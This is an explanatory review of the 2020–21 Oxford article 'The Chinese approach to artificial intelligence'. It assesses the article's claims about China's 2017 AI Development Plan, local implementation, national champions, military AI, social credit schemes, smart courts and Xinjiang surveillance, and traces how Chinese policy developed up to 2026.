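# "The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence" (Roberts, Floridi and others, 2021): its claims, its critics and how it has held up

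## What is the article, and what was the plan it set out to explain?

*The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (2020), by Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, is a research article on why the Chinese government wants artificial intelligence (AI) and which ethical limits on AI it is likely to accept. It focuses on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the Plan), a strategy that China's State Council, roughly the country's cabinet, released in July 2017. The State Council's chief aim was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The article has become a standard English-language citation on Chinese AI policy, but it describes China only up to about April 2020, and Chinese policy has changed considerably since.

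### Authors, dates and versions

All six authors worked at the University of Oxford. Huw Roberts, Josh Cowls, Jessica Morley, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi were at the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of digital technology, and Vincent Wang was in the computer science department. Cowls, Taddeo and Floridi were also affiliated with the Alan Turing Institute in London.

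The work is easy to misdate because it exists in several versions. The preprint, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues' *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence: an Analysis of Policy and Regulation* (2019), is dated 1 September 2019 and does not have "ethics" in its title. The journal *AI & Society* received the manuscript later that month, accepted it in May 2020 and published it online on 17 June 2020. People usually cite Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021), which is the same article in the journal's March 2021 issue. In November 2021 Springer republished it as *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, chapter 5 of a book on AI ethics and governance.

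Although it is dated 2021, "The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence" describes China as it was in spring 2020 at the latest, and much of its evidence is older. Most of the web sources in its reference list were accessed between March and August 2019, and a smaller number in early 2020.

### The question and the evidence

By 2019 there were many English-language reports on Chinese AI. According to Roberts and colleagues, some, such as Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), assessed whether China had the technical capability to carry out its strategy, while others covered a single area, such as security or economic growth. They found no account of the motives behind the strategy as a whole. Their description is a little unfair to Ding, whose subtitle lists "context, components, capabilities, and consequences" and whose report they cite for points well outside technical capability.

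Roberts and colleagues call their method "policy-first". They start from the areas where the government expects AI to help, and ask what it hopes to gain in each and what it fears. They take three such areas from the Plan: international competition, economic development and social governance, which means using policy and public services to manage problems such as ageing, pollution and weak welfare provision. A technology-first study would instead list what Chinese firms and laboratories can build, but they object that such a list soon goes out of date and does little to explain why a government would commit itself to AI for decades. A separate part of the article deals with ethics, using privacy and medicine as its cases. In a footnote, they restrict the word "China" to the approach that the national government decides on.

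*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, independently supports this reading of the Plan. In it, the China scholar Rogier Creemers explains that Chinese planners begin with a "dominant contradiction", the fundamental tension of a historical period, and derive from it layers of smaller problems to solve. He describes the contradiction of 2017 as the tension between the nation's high material needs and its lagging productivity. On that account, the State Council wrote the Plan to address problems the leadership had already named, so it makes sense to ask first what those problems were.

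The article relies entirely on second-hand evidence, with no interviews or original data. Its reference list mixes Chinese government documents, academic work on China's economy, courts and health system, estimates from consultancies such as McKinsey and PwC, think-tank papers, and a great deal of journalism. Five entries have Chinese-language titles. These sources are a fair basis for a synthesis of what outsiders knew at the time, but a weaker one for claims about what officials privately intend or how well a particular system works. Figures such as PwC's estimate that AI could raise China's GDP by up to 26% by 2030 are forecasts.

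### AlphaGo and the policies before 2017

The article opens with the March 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Over 280 million people in China watched. According to Roberts and colleagues, two government insiders called the match a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese AI, after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the United States into the space race.

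Their source is *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Beijing, but Lee tells the story differently. He uses the phrase himself, without attributing it to anyone else, and focuses on a later match, AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese player Ke Jie in May 2017. He also concedes that the excitement in China after the 2016 games "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. The two insiders are probably the two unnamed professors who told *The New York Times* in 2017 that they had advised the government on AI and that the Go defeats had played a role in its ambitions. Quartz relayed their account in *China got a wake up call on AI*. The anonymous advisers' account and Lee's metaphor are enough to show that Go mattered, but not that it caused the Plan.

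Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* names a second trigger, three reports on AI that the Obama administration released later in 2016. China also had a research agenda of its own. That year the Chinese scientist Pan Yunhe published *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), which listed five directions for the field: big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media intelligence, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. All five reappear under nearly the same names in the Plan's goals for 2020. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Pan went on to head the Plan's advisory committee.

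Nor was the Plan the government's first interest in AI. Roberts and colleagues point to three earlier policies:

- "Internet Plus" (2015), guidelines for bringing the internet into every part of the economy, which included support for new AI industries;
- "Made in China 2025" (2015), a ten-year plan for high-tech manufacturing;
- the 13th Five-Year Plan (March 2016), which named AI as one of six critical areas for emerging industries.

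They argue that in each of these AI was one tool among many for reaching some other goal, and that the Plan was the first national document to set out a unified strategy for developing AI itself.

That claim needs qualifying, because the government had published a national plan specifically about AI in May 2016, more than a year before the Plan. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Roberts and colleagues do not discuss it, although the State Council mentions it in the Plan as part of the groundwork. The 2016 plan was meant to carry out Internet Plus, so AI was still serving a wider programme, and to that extent their contrast holds. The 2017 Plan was new in its scale, its 2030 horizon and its backing from the State Council. But it was still tied to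 a wider programme. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to the economic strategy of those years, which included a search for new drivers of growth and the Made in China 2025 industrial policy.

### The Plan and its three steps

The fullest English text of the plan is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy. The State Council completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July.

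The State Council begins the plan by saying that AI has become "a new focus of international competition", a new engine for the economy, and an opportunity for "social construction", as the translators put it. Roberts and colleagues organise their article around these three areas. The State Council lists Chinese strengths, including second place in the world for AI papers and patents and a lead in voice and visual recognition. It also acknowledges that China has no major original results in basic theory or core algorithms, lags in high-end chips, and has far too few top researchers. The risks it lists include lost jobs and violations of privacy. It then sets out tasks ranging from basic research and smart factories to elderly care, courts, military uses and school programming lessons.

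The goals come in three steps.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Above 150 billion yuan | Above 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Above 400 billion yuan | Above 5 trillion yuan | Initial establishment of AI laws, ethical norms and policy systems; capacity to assess and control AI security |
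| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the world's primary AI innovation centre | Above 1 trillion yuan | Above 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

Roberts and colleagues convert the three core-industry figures to about 21, 58 and 147 billion dollars, and leave out the much larger figures for related industries. The core industry would have to grow by roughly 20% a year for a decade to get from the first target to the last. The passage that sets the targets doesn't define "core" or "related", so anyone checking them later has to decide what to count. The targets are also best read as rough estimates. DigiChina later suggested in *AI Policy and China* that the Plan's own drafters might call them "educated guesses".

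The article departs from the State Council's plan on two points. Roberts and colleagues write that China plans to "codify in law" its ethical standards for AI by 2025. The State Council promised only the "initial establishment" of laws and ethical norms, and did not say that the laws would contain the norms.

The article also cuts a quotation so that the State Council appears to describe AI development as "a major strategy to enhance national competitiveness and protect national security". In the full sentence, those words describe the approach of "the world's major developed countries", to which China must respond. The distortion is small, because the State Council goes on to say that China should raise AI to the level of national strategy too. But the cut makes a remark about rivals read as a declaration of China's own strategy, in the passage that introduces the article's discussion of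 military competition. Readers can't easily notice this because the article's reference list has no entry for the Plan.

### A plan is not a law

The Plan is not legislation, although Roberts and colleagues title their section on these documents "AI legislation in China" and call the Plan the first national "legislative effort" devoted to AI. In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council can issue binding administrative regulations. The Plan is neither a law nor an administrative regulation. The legal database China Justice Observer files its entry, *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, under "Government policy".

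A law or regulation imposes duties, and an authority can penalise a company that ignores them. A plan instead sets goals, assigns tasks to ministries and signals where money and official favour will go. No firm broke any rule if the core AI industry missed its target of 150 billion yuan. Ministries then fill in the detail with further plans, such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's action plan for 2018 to 2020, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as one of several such documents. The Plan is not itself a law, since in it the State Council lists laws and regulations on AI among the things China still has to write.

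Creemers warns against dismissing the Plan, although he compares it to a Santa's list and thinks some phrases are there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He argues that officials use political capital to draft such a document and that considerable resources follow.

"The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence" calls the same documents "policy documents" elsewhere, and its discussion of privacy separates a voluntary standard from enforceable legislation. Still, a reader who takes the heading at face value will suppose that China was already regulating AI by law in 2017, whereas the Carnegie Endowment describes the period from 2017 to early 2020 as one of ambitious goals and "minimal regulation". Later studies separate policy documents from law. One published by the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development (CIRSD) sets aside policies meant to stimulate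 the industry and concentrates on binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

### What the authors conclude

Roberts and colleagues conclude that military AI continues an older Chinese strategy of seeking technological advantage over the United States, that it risks an arms race, and that efforts to counteract this are "largely hollow". They find that China is among the countries with the most to gain economically from AI, but that it does too little to support displaced workers, so inequality is likely to grow. AI may ease social problems such as pollution and poor living standards, but with more control over how people behave and less privacy. Ethical rules were at an early stage, mostly broad principles that had not been put into practice. Privacy protections had loopholes for the government, and medical policy put the health of the population ahead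 of the individual. They think the future direction depends on how far the government lets its own interests outweigh ethical concerns.

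## Who carries out the Plan, and what has it brought in industry and defence?

The State Council wrote the Plan but left most of the work to companies and local governments, so Roberts and colleagues call it a highly incentivised "wish list" rather than a central directive. They take the phrase from Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, who set out the idea in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018).

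### How a wish list gets results

Sheehan contrasts the Plan with China's high-speed railway. Central officials designed the network, state-owned companies built most of it, and the government spent about $360 billion on it in a decade. He argues that this method doesn't suit AI, because AI has hundreds of separate uses and private companies do most of the work. The State Council therefore wrote a short statement of objectives, followed by a list of tasks more than ten times as long, which includes maritime robots, parcel sorting and smart fisheries. The list takes effect in four steps:

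1. The State Council publishes it, which tells officials what the leadership would like to have.
2. A mayor or governor picks the items that suit the area and backs them with subsidies, public contracts or demonstration projects.
3. Private companies develop the products.
4. The official points to the results when superiors decide on promotions.

Roberts and colleagues add that provincial leaders serve short terms and win promotion on economic performance, so they have good reason to move fast. Tianjin's city government set up a $5 billion AI fund around the time the Plan came out. By early 2019, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2019), at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, or nearly $15 billion. But the Party does not publish its criteria for judging officials, as Sheehan concedes, so the link between AI projects and careers is an inference.

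Political scientists call this kind of system "fragmented authoritarianism", in which the centre sets goals while ministries and local governments share the work and compete over it. Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, apply the term to Chinese AI policy and repeat the wish-list reading. Their support is not independent, because Floridi also co-wrote the 2020 article and they too quote Sheehan. An essay from Nesta, a British innovation foundation, also quotes him.

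Two legal scholars, Cheng and Lim (2025), provide better evidence in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, which draws on policy documents, contracts and company filings. They found that local governments spent money on quite different parts of the national agenda, as one would expect if officials treated the Plan as a list to choose from. Guizhou offered data centres cheap electricity and land, Shenzhen subsidised research on applications such as smart mobility, and Shandong, an old manufacturing base, supported robotics. The Council on Foreign Relations took the opposite view, that the Plan relied on "old-school centrally guided economic development", but its own analysis found few concrete steps in the document.

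Officials can also pretend to carry out the Plan. Hine and Floridi compared 28 local AI plans with the industry ministry's 2017 action plan and found more than 400 substantial overlaps. Much of this was boilerplate, but Shenzhen and the Nansha district each copied a whole section on healthcare research. Hine and Floridi suggest that some plans may be little more than a formality to show loyalty. They also report that the regional targets for 2020 added up to more than double the national one.

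Sheehan expected waste and corruption worth "likely tens of billions of dollars", and thought the central leadership had accepted this in exchange for growth. Roberts and colleagues argue that local politicians budget badly because they know the centre will rescue their failed projects. Their example is a wave of port building on the east coast, driven by prestige, that left too many ports. The same could plausibly happen in AI, but they cite no AI project that the centre bailed out. The rescue is also less certain than they suggest. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that by 2023 some local governments had debts so severe that many could not pay salaries.

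### National champions

The government endorsed certain companies as "national champions" and gave each a field: Baidu got autonomous driving, Alibaba smart cities, and Tencent computer vision for medical diagnosis. Roberts and colleagues describe a deal in which the companies work towards the government's strategic aims and in return get preference in bidding for contracts, easier access to finance and sometimes protection of their market share.

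Cheng and Lim list 15 champions, four named in 2017, one in 2018 and ten in 2019. On average the state owns 6.17% of them, but its stake ranges from nothing at ten of the companies to 41.6% at Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. Ownership is a poor measure of control, because state investors also hold board seats, and in some technology groups they have "golden shares", stakes of about 1% that can carry a veto over major decisions. Several founders also sit in national political bodies.

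Companies also influence the government. In 2022 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat in a national advisory body to propose policies that would help self-driving cars reach the market. The same year Wuhan became one of the first cities to allow fully driverless commercial taxis, although China had no national law on who is liable when one crashes. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis in Wuhan, and that year one hit a pedestrian and set off a debate about safety. Baidu needed a permissive city government to make this progress in its assigned field.

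It is much harder to show that the title of champion made the difference. Sheehan thought the title mostly recognised what the companies were already doing. Roberts and colleagues partly agree, noting that the champions were already successful before they were chosen and that all of them were also working on smart cities, the field assigned to Alibaba. They give no example of an AI champion winning a contract or a loan because of its status.

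### DeepSeek, "AI Plus" and security

DeepSeek, a small start-up connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer, did more than any other company to change foreign opinion of Chinese AI. It released its R1 model in early 2025, and Singer and Sheehan judge that it put Chinese models at the global frontier. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, is on Cheng and Lim's list of champions. This fits Sheehan's view that the energy would come from private companies, and it suggests that the government was not especially good at picking which ones. But officials had chosen champions for uses such as driving and speech recognition, and in 2017 they had not seen the potential of generative AI.

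Local governments reacted to DeepSeek much as they had to the Plan. Singer and Sheehan describe local governments and state-owned companies hurrying to adopt its models to show that they were advancing the leadership's priorities. The slogan this time was "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through traditional industries. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme" because it signalled an ambition without giving ministries specific duties. Liaoning province responded by setting its own target of a 100 billion yuan AI industry by 2027.

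AI Plus became more specific in August 2025, when the State Council issued formal guidelines with targets for how widely AI should be in use by 2027 and 2030. A programme for manufacturing followed late that year. In December 2026 an official said that over 30% of major manufacturers were using AI, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The official also wanted the national AI fund to attract more private investment. The central government still relies on incentives, but it now also measures adoption and invests its own money.

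Some scholars think security has changed the system more deeply. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that the Party increasingly treats AI as a matter of national security and is asserting control from the top, which weakens the case for fragmented authoritarianism. After DeepSeek's success, for example, provincial authorities in Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

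However, these measures came after the breakthrough, and a provincial government carried out the first two. They show that the state now limits what a successful company may do, but not that Beijing directs its research. Bartley also describes the system as a hybrid rather than as centralised. The wish-list account still explains how AI spreads through the economy. It was always weaker for chips and military work, which Sheehan himself treated as more top-down, and it now looks weaker for the leading model developers too.

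### Growth, consent and jobs

Roberts and colleagues think the government needs AI for political as well as economic reasons. China grew quickly for almost three decades with a large young workforce, heavy investment and a shift from farming to factories. By 2012 the labour force had almost stopped growing and the shift to manufacturing was largely complete, so further growth had to come from innovation. In their view, citizens accept limited political freedom in return for rising living standards. If growth slowed, citizens would become less tolerant of corruption but would have no election in which to express their discontent. Some scholars conclude that the Party must "democratise or die", but Roberts and colleagues doubt this because the Party's political control is so strong.

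AI could supply the growth meant to preserve support for the government, but it could also reduce that support by widening inequality. Automation threatens low- and medium-skilled jobs first and creates work mainly for skilled technicians. Roberts and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could raise employment by 12% over two decades, and reports that robots had already replaced 200,000 workers in the city of Dongguan. They credit China with reforming education for the long term but find little help for people who lose their jobs sooner.

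Later events support part of this. In 2022 growth fell to about 3%, and in June 2023 youth unemployment reached 21.3%. Singer and Sheehan argue that these pressures, together with the shock of ChatGPT, led regulators to soften their draft rules on generative AI. But in 2020 and 2021, when the economy looked strong, the Party fined and investigated China's largest technology companies and wrecked the private tutoring industry. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Beijing favours growth when it feels weak and control when it feels strong. This fits the record better than a constant need for growth.

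The inequality argument also received some official recognition. A follow-up paper, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), finds that China's strategy still puts innovation first but has a newer emphasis on "common prosperity", the Party's slogan for narrowing the wealth gap. It contrasts this with the EU's focus on fundamental rights. But the common prosperity campaign targeted wealth in the technology sector, which does little for factory workers replaced by robots.

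One of the article's job figures can't be right. Roberts and colleagues write that automation might displace a fifth of all manufacturing jobs by 2030, "equating to 100 million workers". That implies 500 million manufacturing workers, or nearly two-thirds of everyone employed in China. Industry and construction together employed a little over 200 million workers in 2018, according to official statistics, and a fifth of that is just over 40 million.

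They cite a 2018 web feature, *Is China Ready for Intelligent Automation?*, but the figure of 100 million probably comes from *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, a 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute. McKinsey estimated that up to 100 million Chinese workers across the whole economy might have to change occupation by 2030 if automation spread quickly. If that is the source, someone combined two separate estimates, and the figure is the high end of a range for changes of occupation in all industries, not specifically in manufacturing.

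### Has the industry met its targets?

By official figures, the AI industry is far ahead of the Plan. The minister of industry, Li Lecheng, put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the Plan's 2025 target and already above its 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan. The ministry repeated the figure in December 2026, so there is no newer total to compare.

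It is hard to say how much of this increase is real growth. Hine and Floridi cite an estimate of 57 billion yuan for the core industry in 2019, against a target of 150 billion for 2020. To reach 1.2 trillion in 2025, the industry would have had to grow by about 66% a year. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) puts the latest annual growth rate at 40%, citing a research institute under the industry ministry. Growth may have been faster in earlier years, but statisticians probably also count more businesses as AI now. The August report drops the word "core" and gives 1.2 trillion as the size of the "AI industry".

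Local figures raise the same doubt. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry at over 550 billion yuan in 2025. That would give Shanghai almost half of China's AI industry, unless the city and the ministry are counting different things.

The industry has probably passed the 2025 target, even allowing for changed definitions, since half the ministry's total would still exceed it. Sheehan expected this in 2018. He thought subsidies and public contracts would work best for the economic goals, because they speed up the sale of existing technology, but he was less sure that they would produce scientific breakthroughs. The industry's size is therefore weak evidence of progress towards the Plan's main aim, world leadership in AI innovation.

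### "Trump-card" weapons and the arms race

Roberts and colleagues see military AI as the latest stage of a strategy China has followed since the late 1990s. It has looked for *shashoujian*, or "trump-card" weapons, which are unorthodox technologies aimed at an enemy's weak points. This is partly because China has less to spend. Its military budget in 2019 was about $175 billion, a third of the American one, so it made more sense to seek a technology that would let it leap ahead than to match the United States in ships and aircraft. Cyber weapons that could disable American military networks were an earlier example. AI appealed to Chinese strategists for similar reasons, and some officers expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which machines make decisions faster than people can.

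Chinese officials also had fears about where this might lead, and Roberts and colleagues list three: that people would lose control of weapons once they had deployed them, that states had no agreed rules for using them, and that a misreading could start or widen a war. China therefore supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. But states could still have developed and produced them. China's definition also covered only fully autonomous weapons, so the ban would not have applied to any system that kept some human involvement.

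This is the main basis for calling efforts to counter an arms race "largely hollow". That is a fair judgement of the proposal, because rivals would keep building the weapons and would have to trust each other not to use them. The paper is less convincing on motive when it suggests that the proposal was partly propaganda to put pressure on democracies whose citizens dislike such weapons, and compares it to China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. A government that truly feared these weapons but also wanted a deterrent might make the same proposal. Roberts and colleagues also rely on a single source for the claim that no major military power was pursuing military AI more aggressively than China.

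He and Heeks report the criticism that Western writers' talk of an "AI cold war" exaggerates the threat from China, serves defence contractors and encourages militarisation on both sides. Hine and Floridi count 205 mentions of China in the full report of the US National Security Commission on AI. Only one of the four national Chinese documents they studied mentions America, eight times and mostly in connection with technical standards. The comparison is uneven because the American report is about security and the Chinese documents are mainly about industry, but it suggests that competition with the United States explains less of China's civilian AI policy than of its military programme.

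The article's verdict of "largely hollow" applies to the position China took between 2016 and early 2020. In November 2026 governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, as *The Science Diplomat* reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty". They have two years to produce a text and have not decided whether it will be legally binding. If China accepted limits on development, or a definition that covered partly autonomous weapons, the verdict would no longer hold.

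### Does every policy serve the Party's survival?

*State, society, and market* (Chen and Xu, 2025) raises a broader objection, that international scholars explain whatever China does by the Party's wish to stay in power. On this account, the Party promotes growth to gain legitimacy and helps citizens so that they don't rebel. No evidence could count against such an explanation. Chen and Xu argue that social and commercial pressures also shape Chinese policy, and support this with two case studies, on protecting children online and regulating content.

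Chen and Xu direct their objection only partly at the 2020 article, which they cite, in its book-chapter version, only as one of several legal studies. They are more critical of the later work, disputing the claim in the follow-up that "responsive authoritarianism" fails minorities and citing Hine and Floridi as an example of ideological "simplifications".

Roberts and colleagues can reasonably reply that they gave companies and local governments a leading part from the start. Two critics, Cheng and Lim, cite the article as an example of the view that China runs AI from the centre, but later cite it in support of their own point that local governments do most of the regulating through incentives.

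But the wish list is an account of who carries out the policy, so it doesn't answer Chen and Xu, who ask why the policy exists. The article is more open to criticism on that question, because Roberts and his co-authors define "China" as the national government and so look only for the government's motives. Their economic argument does treat growth largely as a way to keep public support. The criticism applies less to their discussion of social policy, where they treat pollution and poor welfare provision as real problems that the government wants to solve.

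Chen and Xu's evidence is also limited. Many parents support restrictions on children's gaming, so one would expect society to have some influence here. Chen and Xu leave politically sensitive uses, such as predictive policing, for separate study, and those are the cases where the Party's survival is most likely to be the main motive.

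## Does AI in public services bring welfare, control or both?

Roberts and colleagues argue that AI in public services brings both welfare and control, because the systems meant to repair social welfare, health care and the courts also give the government more say over how people behave.

### From better services to better citizens

When China moved to a market economy, workers lost the cradle-to-grave benefits that state enterprises and rural collectives had provided, and the government struggled to replace them with pensions and health insurance. Growth also badly damaged the environment. Roberts and colleagues cite an estimate that polluted rivers caused 60,000 premature deaths a year. Some of the AI uses they describe, such as predicting air pollution and sorting waste, are ordinary responses to these problems.

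In *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, interprets the Plan's goal of modernising "social governance" as partly improving services and partly using AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes". The State Council presents this ability in the Plan as a way to keep society stable. Roberts and colleagues call the government's efforts to regulate and improve citizens' conduct "moral governance".

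The paper's discussion of elderly care shows how welfare could turn into control. Since at least 2015, China had been linking data from social media, wearable devices and care robots to health records so that old people could keep living at home. Roberts and colleagues warn that officials might one day use the same technology to police "social diseases" such as obesity, though they cite no case of this happening.

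Roberts and colleagues trace the demand for moral governance to a "moral vacuum". Some scholars argue that the upheavals under Mao broke down older norms and that the market reforms put nothing in their place. As evidence of public concern, the paper cites an Ipsos survey in which worry about "moral decline" was twice as high in China as the global average. That ratio doesn't show how many people were worried. A footnote adds that 94% of Chinese respondents thought the country was heading in the right direction, the highest share anywhere. Worrying about moral decline also doesn't necessarily mean wanting the government to score people's morals.

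### Social credit as it stood in 2020

The Social Credit System is the article's main example of moral governance, and Roberts and colleagues described it more carefully than much of the press did at the time. They describe three loosely related kinds of scheme: national blacklists that combine data from government agencies, scoring schemes run by local governments, and programmes run by private companies. Most of these were not connected, and some local trials used little more than pen and paper.

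"The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence" raises two main ethical worries about the social credit system. The first is that people could be judged on vague criteria. Fuzhou, for example, scored residents on "employment strength", which meant being hard-working, conscientious and meticulous. National blacklists were clearer because they listed people who had broken a law, but some of the laws were themselves vague, such as the ban on spreading information that seriously disturbs social order. The second worry is exclusion, because a penalty in one area could spread to others. Agencies had begun signing agreements with companies to keep blacklisted people off flights, for example.

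A later study of one city supports both worries. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas examined the 2019 rules of a "national model" social credit scheme in a city of a million people, which they call Meritown. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, describes the scheme. Every adult started with 1,000 points, and 389 rules raised or lowered that score. Residents gained 50 points for 300 hours of volunteering and lost 50 for abusing a family member. The best-rated residents got perks such as discounts on heating, while the police monitored the worst-rated.

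About two-thirds of the offences were already punishable by law. The rest gave local officials power over legal conduct. Petitioning the local government, which is legal, made up 67% of the political offences serious enough to lower a resident's grade at once. The scheme also treated rural and urban residents unequally. According to SCCEI, rural residents' share of the penalties was 28%, compared with 12% for urban residents, but their share of the reward opportunities was only 6%, compared with 48%.

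Meritown is not typical, since only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had a scheme like this. Its scheme also shows little sign of using AI. The city took data from banks and the traffic police, but staff of village and neighbourhood committees reported everyday behaviour such as how people disposed of their rubbish. This weakens the case made in the article, whose clearest evidence that the government meant to use AI for moral governance is the State Council's 2014 outline for the Social Credit System, which came three years before the Plan.

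### Did the public approve?

In 2019 the political scientist Genia Kostka published the first survey of Chinese opinion on social credit. According to MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, 80% of respondents approved of it somewhat or strongly. Roberts and colleagues doubted this result because of problems with the method, especially the translation of "social credit system", and suggested that the answers might reflect a general lack of awareness rather than support.

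The survey's figures partly support them. Only 11% of respondents living in places with a government pilot knew they were part of one. More than 80% used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit, a voluntary score from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Many of them may have been thinking of that scheme when they said they approved.

Kostka later found that approval depends on what people know. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, 2022) describes an experiment with 750 college students in three regions. Students who learned about the system's repressive potential supported it significantly less. This suggests that the 80% figure was partly a product of what the state had chosen to publicise, although college students are not representative of the country and a fall in support does not mean that a majority were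 opposed.

Support for social credit also varies with what people stand to gain or lose. It is higher among wealthy, educated and urban people, but SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* reports that Party members are less likely to approve. This may be because they face closer scrutiny. In Meritown, government employees could lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to clients.

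### What became of social credit

The central government began restraining the local schemes before the article appeared. In July 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, ordered that local points could bring rewards but not penalties. Roberts and colleagues don't mention this order. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* describes what followed. During the pandemic some cities blacklisted people who refused to wear masks or take tests, and criticism of the schemes grew. In late 2020 the central government limited blacklisting to serious breaches of the law, and most of the schemes then ended or faded away. Rongcheng, a county that had pioneered compulsory scoring, made its scheme voluntary. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

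China still has no national law on social credit. The NDRC published a draft in November 2022. Trauth-Goik and Sel (2022) criticised it in *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?* as largely a compilation of existing rules with few unifying principles. NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation, listed the law as "not yet enacted" in January 2026 on its page *Social Credit System Development Law*.

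The government has instead issued guidelines and lists. In March 2025 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published 23 measures to improve the system, and the NDRC admitted that its rules were inconsistent and that agencies shared too little information. 第一财经's *一财社论：以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese business outlet, explains the lists that followed. In March 2026 the NDRC and the central bank issued a list of permitted punishments, which was meant to stop local governments and ministries from adding their own. In November they issued a list of more than 200 rewards for 25 classes of "trustworthy" people and organisations. Airlines, banks and internet companies provide some of these rewards, such as easier boarding and membership perks.

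People can now also get off a blacklist more easily, under new rules on "credit repair" that took effect in April 2026. According to 倪 (2026), in *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*, China's financial regulator began its own blacklist in October, but it has to warn people before listing them and hear their objections, and they can apply for early removal after a year. The courts' list of people who have not complied with a judgment matters most for individuals. It had about nine million names in 2024. According to 经济日报's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), the courts made about 2.34 million new entries in 2025 and removed 2.67 million through credit repair. The penalties can still be harsh. The China Story mentions companies that the courts blacklisted over an unpaid fine of 500 yuan (about $70), whose executives then could not fly or leave the country.

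Roberts and colleagues thought it likely that some form of social credit would "play a central role" in China's AI-enabled governance. So far this forecast has mostly failed. The system survives mainly as a way to make companies and debtors obey existing law, and officials and judges decide who goes on its lists. It also isn't unified. In August 2026, a columnist complained in 财新网's *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* that a well-known economist had confused government credit records, bank credit, court blacklists and ratings on internet platforms, which are all separate.

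The forecast could still come true for companies. Regulators have been building an index that estimates how likely each company is to break the law and how much harm that would do, and they use it to decide how often to inspect the company. The law firm CMS reports that in April 2026 the State Council released a plan to evaluate companies under a single system. Neither measure would score the conduct of ordinary citizens, which was the article's main concern.

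### Courts and Xinjiang

AI has had a more direct role in the courts. Judges in China faced interference from local officials and often decided similar cases differently. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court told them to refer to similar cases in their reasoning, and courts began to buy software to help. Roberts and colleagues describe one kind that finds similar judgments for the judge to consult, and another that compares a judge's decision with earlier ones and alerts the judge's superiors if it looks abnormal. These alerts may reduce corruption and arbitrary sentences, but they also give senior officials another way to put pressure on a judge. However, early users found the software too imprecise.

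In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court ruled that AI may assist judges but must never replace them, however advanced it becomes. The same ruling supports warnings about judgments that deviate from the norm, so the court kept the use of AI for supervision. Backer (2025), in *Smart Regulation, Smart Society, Smart Courts and Smart Party*, still calls smart courts an "emerging" regime and discusses them as part of the same project as social credit.

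Xinjiang is the strongest evidence that China uses AI for control, but the article gives it only a few lines. Roberts and colleagues report that authorities there used facial recognition and mobile phone apps to track the Uyghur population, whom the government portrays as potential terrorists. This tracking has no obvious welfare purpose. According to MERICS, the Party reconciles it with its statements on AI ethics by treating security and stability as the highest collective goods. The Party therefore sees no contradiction between protecting the majority from harmful AI and using AI against a minority that it considers a threat.

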